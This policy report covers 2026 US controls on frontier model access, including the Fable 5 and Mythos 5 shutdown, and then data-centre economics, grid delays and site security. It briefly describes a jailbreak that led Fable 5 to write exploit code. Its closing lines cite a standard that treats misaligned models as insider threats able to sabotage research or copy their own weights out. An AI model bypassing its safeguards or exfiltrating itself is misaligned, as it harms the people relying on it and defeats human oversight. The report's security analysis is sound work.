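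Other governments also examine models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models, but its powers to do so are published in the AI Act. RUSI criticizes the American scheme for using a classified threshold, so outsiders can't see which models qualify or why.

### The letter of June 12

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of a newer model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

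At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an individual licence before supplying "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreigner anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company failed to comply. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main passage. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

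Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models running. Checking nationality would have been difficult even with more notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from other companies' software, so a foreign employee of an American customer can use a model without logging in to Anthropic.

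Lutnick did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit-writing task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

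The administration instead says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Members of Congress later asked Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, whether the letter followed a call from Amazon's chief executive. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global, and he said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. Anthropic has a clear interest in playing the jailbreak down, but it has published results that other people can try to reproduce, and the administration's public defence has been much less specific.

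Banning foreigners did not address the risk well, however large the risk was, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Export law let the Commerce Department act within hours, but only against foreigners.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in an article on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

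Mayer Brown considers the use of both provisions new. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights, as controlled technology. The legal definition of "technology" also covers only information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. His letter contradicted the department's opinions on remote use, which were still on its website. He also applied a rule about the spies of a few countries to all foreigners.

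The essay in the Harvard Law Review adds a possible defence for Anthropic, because the regulations exempt some software that is already widely available and Fable 5 had been on general release for three days.

An analysis in Lawfare finds the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But Anthropic, the company most affected, chose to negotiate instead of suing, so it never tested these arguments in court. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to strike down the order. A week later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls.

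### From an approved list to general release

The first exemptions came on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Lutnick cleared more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. He listed them in an annex to his letter and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so access now depended on whether a person's employer was on the list rather than on the person's nationality. A Danish engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at the insurer in Copenhagen.

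Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. DW reports that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

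Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but stops harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 18 days offline.

Not everyone who had been using Mythos 5 regained access. On June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. It was seeking officials' agreement even though export controls no longer required a licence for that access.

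### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On the same day as the first exemptions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release, and called it a short-term step. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the limited one.

This time, the developer's original plan is public. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. So the government made the decision, even though it only requested the change and OpenAI announced it.

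The GPT-5.6 case also matters because it can't be put down to a grudge, as the June letter might be. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was not in a feud with the administration. In February and March, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, Trump and the Secretary of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the administration's record justifying those actions as "slim".

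It might still explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got a threat of prosecution. Timing could also explain the difference, since officials could ask OpenAI to wait before launching GPT-5.6, but Fable 5 was already in public use.

### A review framework kept secret

The government's role grew over the summer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report of July 17 that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The programme required government approval of the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

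In early August, the administration finished the review framework that Trump had ordered in June. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this but gave no details. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks to Axios. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece that summarises the leaks, says the framework covers closed models but not open-source ones. During the 30-day review, the developer's own employees face limits on using the new model.

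According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, which also draws on Axios, the public would not learn which companies take part, how the government evaluates a model, or who the trusted partners are. The article accepts that some test details should stay secret because attackers could use them, but says this does not justify hiding basic definitions.

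The secrecy affected companies that wanted to join as well as the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reports confusion about the programme outside the administration. A company that can't find out the criteria can't work towards meeting them, and one that fails to get in may never know whether the reason was its security, its foreign ties or its politics. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration approves one political party's national committee before an election but not the other's. Under the current arrangement, outsiders would have no way to notice if this happened.

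The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, when CBS News checked. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

### Which restrictions the developers chose

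Limited releases continued into the autumn. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in October that Google had opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model only to selected users. The launch would have looked much the same to outsiders whether Google was short of chips, worried about misuse or responding to a request from officials.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This latest restriction is easier to classify because it has the same rationale as the original Glasswing list.

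| From | Model | Who decided | Stated reason | Who went without | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking ability, with safeguards not ready | Everyone outside Glasswing | No general release planned |
| Late April | Mythos Preview | White House, by objecting | Security and, reportedly, compute | About 70 proposed organisations | About five weeks, until a larger expansion |
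| June 12 | Fable 5 | Commerce Department | No details in the letter; a jailbreak, according to Anthropic | All users | 18 days |
| June 12 | Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Same as for Fable 5 | All Glasswing partners using it | 14 days for approved US organisations, longer for other partners |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Security concerns | Everyone outside a small group of partners | 12 days until approval of a broad launch |
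| November 30 | New Anthropic frontier models | Anthropic | Misuse filters need to improve | The general public | Until the filters improve |

Anthropic chose the longest restrictions itself. The government's known blocks on general release each lasted less than three weeks. METR's data suggest that the tasks the best models can complete get only about 10% longer in 18 days, so hardly anyone fell behind the frontier because of the June shutdown. The shutdown did damage because it was sudden. A company that had built Fable 5 into its products on Wednesday had to replace it on Friday evening.

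A bank that wants the version with fewer safeguards has to satisfy Anthropic and, if CNBC's sources are right, the government as well, and neither has promised a date.

### What allied governments can use

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost access within days, according to Chatham House. Soon afterwards, European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France. RUSI says they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusions, though Chatham House reports talk of a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI.

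Semafor reports that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. They reportedly meant a South Korean telecommunications company. An allied country can therefore lose access because of one company's business ties.

The EU was still asking for access to Mythos on July 1. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and had GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's cybersecurity model, in the meantime. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports the remark and notes that the EU had joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, only the week before. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

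Since July, allied governments have been able to use whatever the developers sell to the public, including Fable 5. Fable 5 is very capable, but it passes many cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, so it is a poor substitute for Mythos 5 in the work for which governments most wanted Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access to Fable 5 before the launch to help test its safeguards, but testing a model for its developer does not leave a government free to use it to defend hospitals and power stations.

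Applying for access to the less restricted models has become somewhat easier. On October 6, Anthropic opened three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program to qualifying security professionals and moved existing Glasswing members into one of those tiers. The models on offer include Mythos 5.1. The announcement mentions neither nationality nor government approval. But a week later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

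An allied government can use the best generally available models, and its security staff can apply for further access. It is not established whether the European Commission or other allied governments have since obtained Mythos-class models for their own use. None of these arrangements gives an ally a right to continued access, and in its June letters the Commerce Department kept the option of withdrawing access.

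### A licensing system or an improvisation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system. It concedes that no single step created one, but says the government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also says that any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic will hesitate to refuse a request. Its strongest example is from July 8, when OpenAI waited for officials to approve a launch even though no law required their approval.

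Chatham House sees the administration's actions as volatile and improvised. In less than three weeks, the administration banned foreign access, exempted a list of American organisations and then dropped the ban. A government with a settled licensing policy would probably not have excluded its allies' cyber defenders by accident, or used a regulation about military intelligence to restrict access. Spencer Fane's view falls between the two readings, since it describes the June settlement as a ceasefire, which implies that the dispute could resume.

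The bans look improvised and ended quickly, but the practice of asking officials first continued. Anthropic was still clearing foreign partners with the government after the controls ended, its June commitments extend to future models, and the administration later finished a framework and kept it secret. On this evidence, the United States has an informal approval process that usually causes short delays, and the government can still resort to an export ban. The process falls short of a licensing system because there is no general legal duty to apply and no known case of a permanent refusal. It is also harder to challenge than a licensing system, because a company can't easily appeal against a request.

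The few episodes so far show that the government can shut down a leading commercial model worldwide in one evening. They are a poor basis for predicting the next few years, because they all involve one administration, two companies and one kind of dangerous ability. A new president could drop the practice or write it into law.

The public record is also incomplete. Because of the framework's secrecy, the public would not know if officials had asked for other delays since August, so the absence of reported requests in the autumn is weak evidence that the government is intervening less.

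The events give less support to Leicht's prediction that officials would use access as a bargaining chip. The reported reasons for each restriction concerned security or, in one case, compute. In July the Commission's spokesperson insisted that EU laws were "not up for negotiation", which suggests Brussels expected Washington to ask for legal changes in return for a model. Neither Axios nor Chatham House reports that it had done so.

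One change since June could make another ban last longer. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users this way, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only them. American companies lost Fable 5 along with everyone else in June, so they had good reason to want it back. In another ban they might keep their access and have little reason to press for its end.

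## Expanding data-centre capacity: what financial models show

Developers rationed access in early 2026 because they had too few chips. Leicht recommends building more data centres, arguing that every chip that starts running this year makes wider access more likely in three years. A government that wants to attract data centres can offer cheap electricity, tax breaks or quick approvals, and it needs to know which matters most to the companies that build them.

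In June, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which compares these offers using a financial model. The paper finds that getting a data centre running quickly is worth more to its owner than cheap power or low taxes.

### A data centre on paper

The model covers twelve years of operation at a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre. Such a site could hold roughly 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, making it large but much smaller than the biggest projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran the model for ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

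For each country they estimated what the owner would pay for chips, buildings, electrical equipment, power, staff and taxes, and how long the project would take to open. They assumed that a large technology company funds the project with its own cash, replaces the chips every four years and keeps them busy 70% of the time. They also assumed that each chip earns $10 an hour at first, then less as newer chips come out. They ran two versions for every country and averaged the results. In one, the company waits for a grid connection, and in the other it generates power from gas on site until the connection is ready.

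The model's output is the project's life-cycle value:

life-cycle value = sum of (cash flow in year t ÷ 1.06^t) + terminal value ÷ 1.06^T

The 1.06 comes from a discount rate of about 6% a year after inflation, their estimate of a large technology company's cost of capital. The terminal value is the site's value after year T, when its twelve years of operation end. They set it at eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. For a typical US site, the total is about $10 billion.

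### What a year's delay costs

A one-year delay reduces that value by about $550 million, or 5.5%. The loss is small for a site that earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, because the delay postpones income rather than eliminating it, and postpones much of the spending too.

| Change to the US project | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
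| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Equipment no longer tax-deductible upfront | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Delaying every cash flow by a year divides the total by 1.06, which lowers it by 5.7%, or about $570 million. This is close to the result in the first row, so the cost of delay in this financial model is almost entirely the cost of capital. A company that pays more to raise money would lose a larger share. At a 12% discount rate, a year's delay would cost nearly 11% of the project's value. An AI developer might lose even more, because it would also train its next AI model later than its rivals, and the financial model counts only the rental value of the chips.

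Electricity costs a US site less than 5% of its annual revenue under the model's main assumptions, so it matters less than many governments assume. Chips and other computing equipment make up around 70% of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour don't help much either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least double the US price for power if that lets it open a site a year sooner.

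Revenue has a bigger effect than any of these. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the project's value, since most costs stay the same. If the same ratio holds for a fall, a lasting 10% drop in chip rents would cost the owner about as much as a three-year delay. Some rents fell by that much in November 2026 alone. The assumed rent of $10 an hour may also be high. It is close to the lowest on-demand price for a GB200 in May, but the B200, a chip of the same generation, rented for about half as much in June.

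These uncertainties matter more to an investor deciding whether to build than to a government deciding which obstacle to remove first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed the same revenue in all ten countries, so an error in the price of chips affects them all. South Korea might be an exception. They found that customers there paid 23% more for cloud access to an older generation of chips, which would make the country a better location than the model suggests.

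### Which countries build fastest

Time to power is the time from approval of a data-centre project to the first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years. These figures exclude the early search for a site, because they count only from when a project has its main permits and a plan for getting power. They also exclude the further year it takes to bring all 100 megawatts into use.

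The UAE ranks first in overall value, about 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India follow, in that order, and Germany ranks last. But modest changes in speed are enough to change the order.

| Scenario | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| United States one year slower | Falls from second to fifth |
| United States nine months faster | Rises from second to first |
| India one year faster | Rises from fifth to second |
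| UAE 18 months slower | Falls from first to fourth |

The leading countries in the first row are close together. A year's delay lowers the value of a US site by only 5.5%, but that is enough to put it behind Finland, Canada and India. The estimates of speed are not precise enough to rank countries this close. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from 20 projects that Epoch AI tracks, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the list may favour unusually fast projects. For the grid in India, they relied mainly on two projects by one company. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, so the gap between the United States and Germany is much more reliable than the order of the top five.

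GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* offers a partial check on the Carnegie model, using a separate cost model that also compares 100-megawatt sites. It finds similar total costs in the UAE and the United States, but it leaves out the time needed to connect to the grid. The UAE's lead in the Carnegie model therefore depends heavily on its speed, which is estimated largely from Epoch AI's forecast for a single project, OpenAI's Stargate UAE.

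The ranking also excludes the effects of the war between the United States and Iran, during which Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled these separately, but they had little data on the war's real effects and call their estimates highly uncertain. In the short-war scenario, a project opens six months late, construction other than computing equipment costs 10% more, and insurers charge 0.5% of the capital cost each year. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. In the long-war scenario, with a one-year delay, a 20% rise in the same construction costs and a 1% annual insurance charge, the UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind.

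### Why projects wait

The developer of a large data centre must apply for a connection to get grid power. The grid operator then studies whether its lines and power stations could supply the site when other customers are using the most electricity. Several planned sites will need more than one gigawatt, the entire output of a typical nuclear power station, so the operator often finds that the grid needs more equipment first.

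The study itself can take years because the queue is full of requests that developers will never follow through on. Developers apply in several places for the same project, or before they have money or a customer, and the operator has to plan for every request. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that about two-thirds of requests are withdrawn when developers have to pay to stay in the queue. The International Energy Agency and local reports put the wait at up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, and five to seven in the United Kingdom. The US average is one to three years.

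If the region lacks generating capacity, someone has to build a power station or a wind or solar farm, which then joins its own queue. In 2024 the median US project above 20 megawatts waited 30 months for approval and took another 35 months to start operating. Operators designed this process for a few big power stations, and the many smaller renewable projects have overwhelmed it.

Waiting for transformers can delay a site that already has permission to connect to the grid. Transformers convert electricity between the high voltages used over long distances and the lower ones customers need. Large ones are made to order, and the average wait in North America is now more than two years, up from one year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Some buyers wait five years. Only one American company makes the kind of steel transformers need, and it can't meet demand.

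New transmission lines take the longest because they cross land with many owners, often in several jurisdictions. The United States built about 700 miles of them a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016. South Korea planned to finish a line from its east coast to the Seoul region in 2019, but the project is now eight years behind schedule.

Permits for land, construction and air pollution add to the wait, but officials can speed them up more easily than they can build a power line. Texas took 11 days to approve ten gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. In Indiana, construction of a data centre for Amazon and Anthropic went ahead while officials were considering its air permits, and nearly 500 megawatts were running within 18 months. In the UAE, the government can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first.

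### Gas turbines as a bridge

Many developers now power data centres with gas turbines or engines installed beside them until grid electricity arrives. This arrangement, known as behind-the-meter power, can save a year or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's without it.

Colossus 1, the Tennessee site that Anthropic leased in May 2026, shows the benefits and drawbacks of this. Anthropic got the extra capacity quickly partly because the site had been built unusually fast, in a way that bypassed some normal environmental checks. Its owner ran mobile gas generators there before it had formal air permits.

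On-site gas power is taking longer to install as more companies choose it. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028, and analysts put the wait for large turbines at two to three years or more. On-site gas also costs more per unit of power than the grid in most markets, and the site needs spare turbines or batteries in case a turbine fails. It works well for a few hundred megawatts but becomes hard to manage at gigawatt scale, where few contractors have experience.

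Cleaner equipment also has drawbacks. Fuel cells arrive within three or four months but cost significantly more. Solar panels are cheap and quick to make, but a data centre that depends on them needs large batteries and a lot of land. A solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits for that land were the main obstacle, so a fast approval process for clean on-site power could help.

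### Ways to shorten the wait

Charging developers to hold a place in the queue is probably the easiest reform. It costs the public nothing and removes requests that only slow down real projects. A fast-track review for chosen data centres can also work, but its benefits are narrower. If the grid has no spare capacity, moving one site to the front makes a factory or another data centre wait longer.

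Grid operators can also connect new power stations before finishing every upgrade and order them to reduce output when lines are overloaded. Texas does this and connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Britain introduced a similar rule in 2010 and cut average waits by five years. But the British operator must compensate power stations when it reduces their output, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year. Texas does not pay this compensation.

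Flexible demand could free up more capacity. Grid operators plan for the busiest hours of the year, so most of the time the grid has power to spare. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those sites reduced their use of the grid 1% of the time, or roughly 88 hours a year. Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to use a little over 100 gigawatts by 2030. To reduce its use, a site could run on batteries, postpone training or send requests to another region. In March 2026 Google said it was writing one gigawatt of such reductions into its contracts with utilities. *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (Savalia, 2026) argues that customers who are ready to reduce their use in this way will get power sooner.

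Subsidies look like poor value by comparison. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators, which could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. The owner would gain about as much by opening a year earlier, but the Indian treasury would bear the cost of the tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call money spent on cheaper electricity for data centres "likely to be money wasted", because a site that can get power is already profitable. They see a better case for helping manufacturers of transformers and turbines, if a lack of investment is what limits production.

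### What governments have tried

In October 2025 the US Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states, to consider national rules for connecting users that draw more than 20 megawatts to the grid. POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* describes the proposal and the more than 3,500 pages of comments that followed.

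FERC started with PJM, the country's largest grid operator. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centres beside power stations, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. For example, a site could use the grid's spare power until the necessary upgrades were finished, or pay for a fixed amount and never draw more.

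On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM and five other regional operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the order fell short of what the Trump administration had wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte promised that FERC would impose its own solutions on any operator that failed to act.

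In the first big proposal after that, PJM wanted to cut power when supply was tight to large users that had not arranged new generation to match their demand. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

PJM tried again on November 16 with a plan to study new data centres and new power stations together in a 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as the current one. The first applications would open in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Even if FERC agrees, the first studies would finish near the end of 2028, and construction of any upgrades would follow. The other five operators have also filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's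 Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that they use similar tools, such as deposits and flexible service, but differ on who pays and whether a project must bring its own power.

Britain's main attempt is its AI Growth Zones, where data centres get discounted electricity, quicker planning decisions and faster grid connections. The government hopes to cut up to five years from the wait, but as of June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues considered this unproven. One 720-megawatt project in Northumberland is expected to start operating in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

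The EU has made less progress. It plans up to five "Gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, and received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later it had not begun construction. Stargate Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December. France took a more practical approach by identifying 12 sites that already had land permits and four near power stations that could connect almost immediately.

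There is no evidence yet that any of these programmes shortens the wait for a large data centre. The American reforms are still proposals, and state officials and on-site power did more than FERC to speed up the projects in Texas and Indiana.

### From more chips to wider access

More capacity clearly helps when a shortage of chips keeps customers out, as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 showed. But the owner of a new data centre may use it for something other than serving more customers. The Carnegie model assumes that a site does mostly training when its chips are new and moves to inference later. If so, customers would get the chips once they were no longer the best.

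The remaining capacity goes to whoever pays most. This helps other customers a little, because the winning bidder stops competing for chips elsewhere, but it does not help a hospital or a small country that already could not afford frontier AI.

New data centres do not help when access is restricted for security reasons. The June order would have cut off foreign users of Fable 5 no matter how many chips Anthropic had. Leicht accepts this and proposes separate remedies for the security problem, such as better cyber defences and stronger protection for data centres abroad.

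Restricting who may buy access to AI can also discourage data-centre construction. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that investors in AI data centres are counting on customers worldwide, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved companies. In the Carnegie model, a small loss of revenue hurts a project more than a long wait for a grid connection, which supports the general point. A government that speeds up permits while limiting who may buy access could end up with less capacity than if it had done neither.

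Having a data centre nearby doesn't guarantee access either. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) recommends that the United States use sites in Britain and Australia to get around its own power shortages, but keep frontier training at home and among its closest allies. Most other partners would get less advanced compute. Leicht criticises middle powers in *Datacenter Delusions* for building without deciding what the chips are for, and later told 80,000 Hours that countries should ask for guaranteed access in return for hosting.

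### Building more or building elsewhere

Leicht recommends many of the same reforms as Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie, but they want different results. Leicht wants many more data centres, as soon as possible, to end the shortage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host a larger share of the buildout, partly so that those countries rely less on the Gulf and stay ahead of China, but write that the need is "not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout".

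The effect of their reforms depends on which input is scarcest. If it is chips, a country that connects data centres faster will mostly attract chips that would have gone elsewhere. The Carnegie researchers would get the shift they want, but customers worldwide would have little more compute to share. If it is power, faster connections would let companies switch on chips that would otherwise sit idle, and total compute would grow. Leicht would then be right about access, and the reforms would also speed up AI development, whether or not anyone intended it.

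There is evidence for both. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the company's biggest problem is power, not a glut of compute. But chips and memory were also in short supply in 2026. Grid reform alone would probably produce some of each result, and would affect the total more once chip production catches up.

### Objections to building fast

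Local opposition now limits data-centre construction in the United States. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the broadest proposals to fail but warn companies against dismissing the anger behind them.

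Residents have good reason to worry about their electricity bills. PJM forecasts that peak demand in its region will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026) reports that on November 30 consumer advocates asked FERC to postpone PJM's December auction for generating capacity because data centres could push up household bills. Making data centres pay for their own grid upgrades would address part of this complaint, but it would not help if demand grew faster than the supply of electricity.

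Gas is the quickest way to power a data centre, but also one of the dirtiest. A gas-fired plant that Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. Solar power with batteries is a plausible alternative in sunny places, and Meta's site in Mesa, Arizona, already draws on 300 megawatts of it. But developers that care most about speed will choose whatever equipment is available, so emissions are likely to rise unless officials make clean power a condition of fast approval. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that faster reviews could also miss environmental damage.

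Overbuilding is mainly a risk to investors, but it becomes a public problem when governments have paid for some of the construction or promised decades of tax relief. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that faster permitting puts less public money at risk than subsidies do, which makes it the safer choice for a government that suspects a bubble. Households could still have to pay for power lines to data centres that never open, unless developers have put down large enough deposits.

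The hardest objection to expanding capacity is that more chips let developers train more powerful models sooner, and some people who study AI risks would prefer them to have more time to make those models safe. Leicht tells these critics to "think again", because a shortage leaves advanced AI in the hands of a few. That is a good argument against scarcity, but it doesn't show that the benefit of wider access outweighs the danger of faster progress.

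Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that a close race with China would pressure democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear lead would ease that pressure. This benefit depends on the leading companies using their advantage to slow down, but the same paper lists faster training of the next model among the benefits of opening a data centre early. A government could try to separate the two effects by giving priority to sites that reserve their chips for serving customers. The paper's suggested conditions for fast approval cover clean energy, grid costs and local economic benefits, but not how the owner uses the chips.

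## Securing data centres: threats, incidents and standards

A new data centre abroad widens access to frontier AI only if a developer is willing to run its models there. Every site that serves a model holds a copy of its weights, the thing a thief would most want. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that anyone who stole the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them. The thief could remove the model's safeguards, and the developer could not switch off the stolen copy.

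Leicht therefore advises countries that want to import frontier AI to secure their data centres, so that American companies risk less by running models there. Better security could make more countries acceptable hosts to both developers and the US government.

This would improve access mostly indirectly. The insurer in Copenhagen can already send its requests to Virginia, so it doesn't need a copy of the weights in Denmark. But developers short of chips would have more countries to choose from and could build wherever power was available soonest, and the host countries would have something to bargain with.

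### What could go wrong at a site

| Threat | What the attacker could gain | Basis for the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights over a network | A working copy of the model | Expert assessment, and Chinese intrusions into other US networks |
| Insiders | Weights, encryption keys or research methods, or a chance to sabotage a model | Expert assessment |
| Tampered or monitored hardware | Hidden access to the site's systems | Expert assessment |
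| Physical attack | Disruption or destruction | Iranian strikes in March and April 2026 |
| Seizure or coercion by the host government | Chips, data or political leverage | Expert assessment of host countries' legal powers |

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, who consulted 21 security experts for IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, call model weights "uniquely defensible" because the files run to terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data, and it is hard to move it out of a building unnoticed. But Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected inside important American networks for months or even years, which would give them time to try to extract the weights.

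Research methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND has since extended its 2024 work to cover them, and notes that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. Much of it stays at a developer's headquarters, so guarding a foreign data centre protects a finished model better than it protects the knowledge of how to build one.

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich think the industry has neglected attacks on hardware. Attackers could tamper with chips, cables or cooling equipment before installation, or work out secrets such as encryption keys by measuring a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Independent researchers struggle to check for such weaknesses because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

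*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes AI models among the possible insider threats, because a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the facility.

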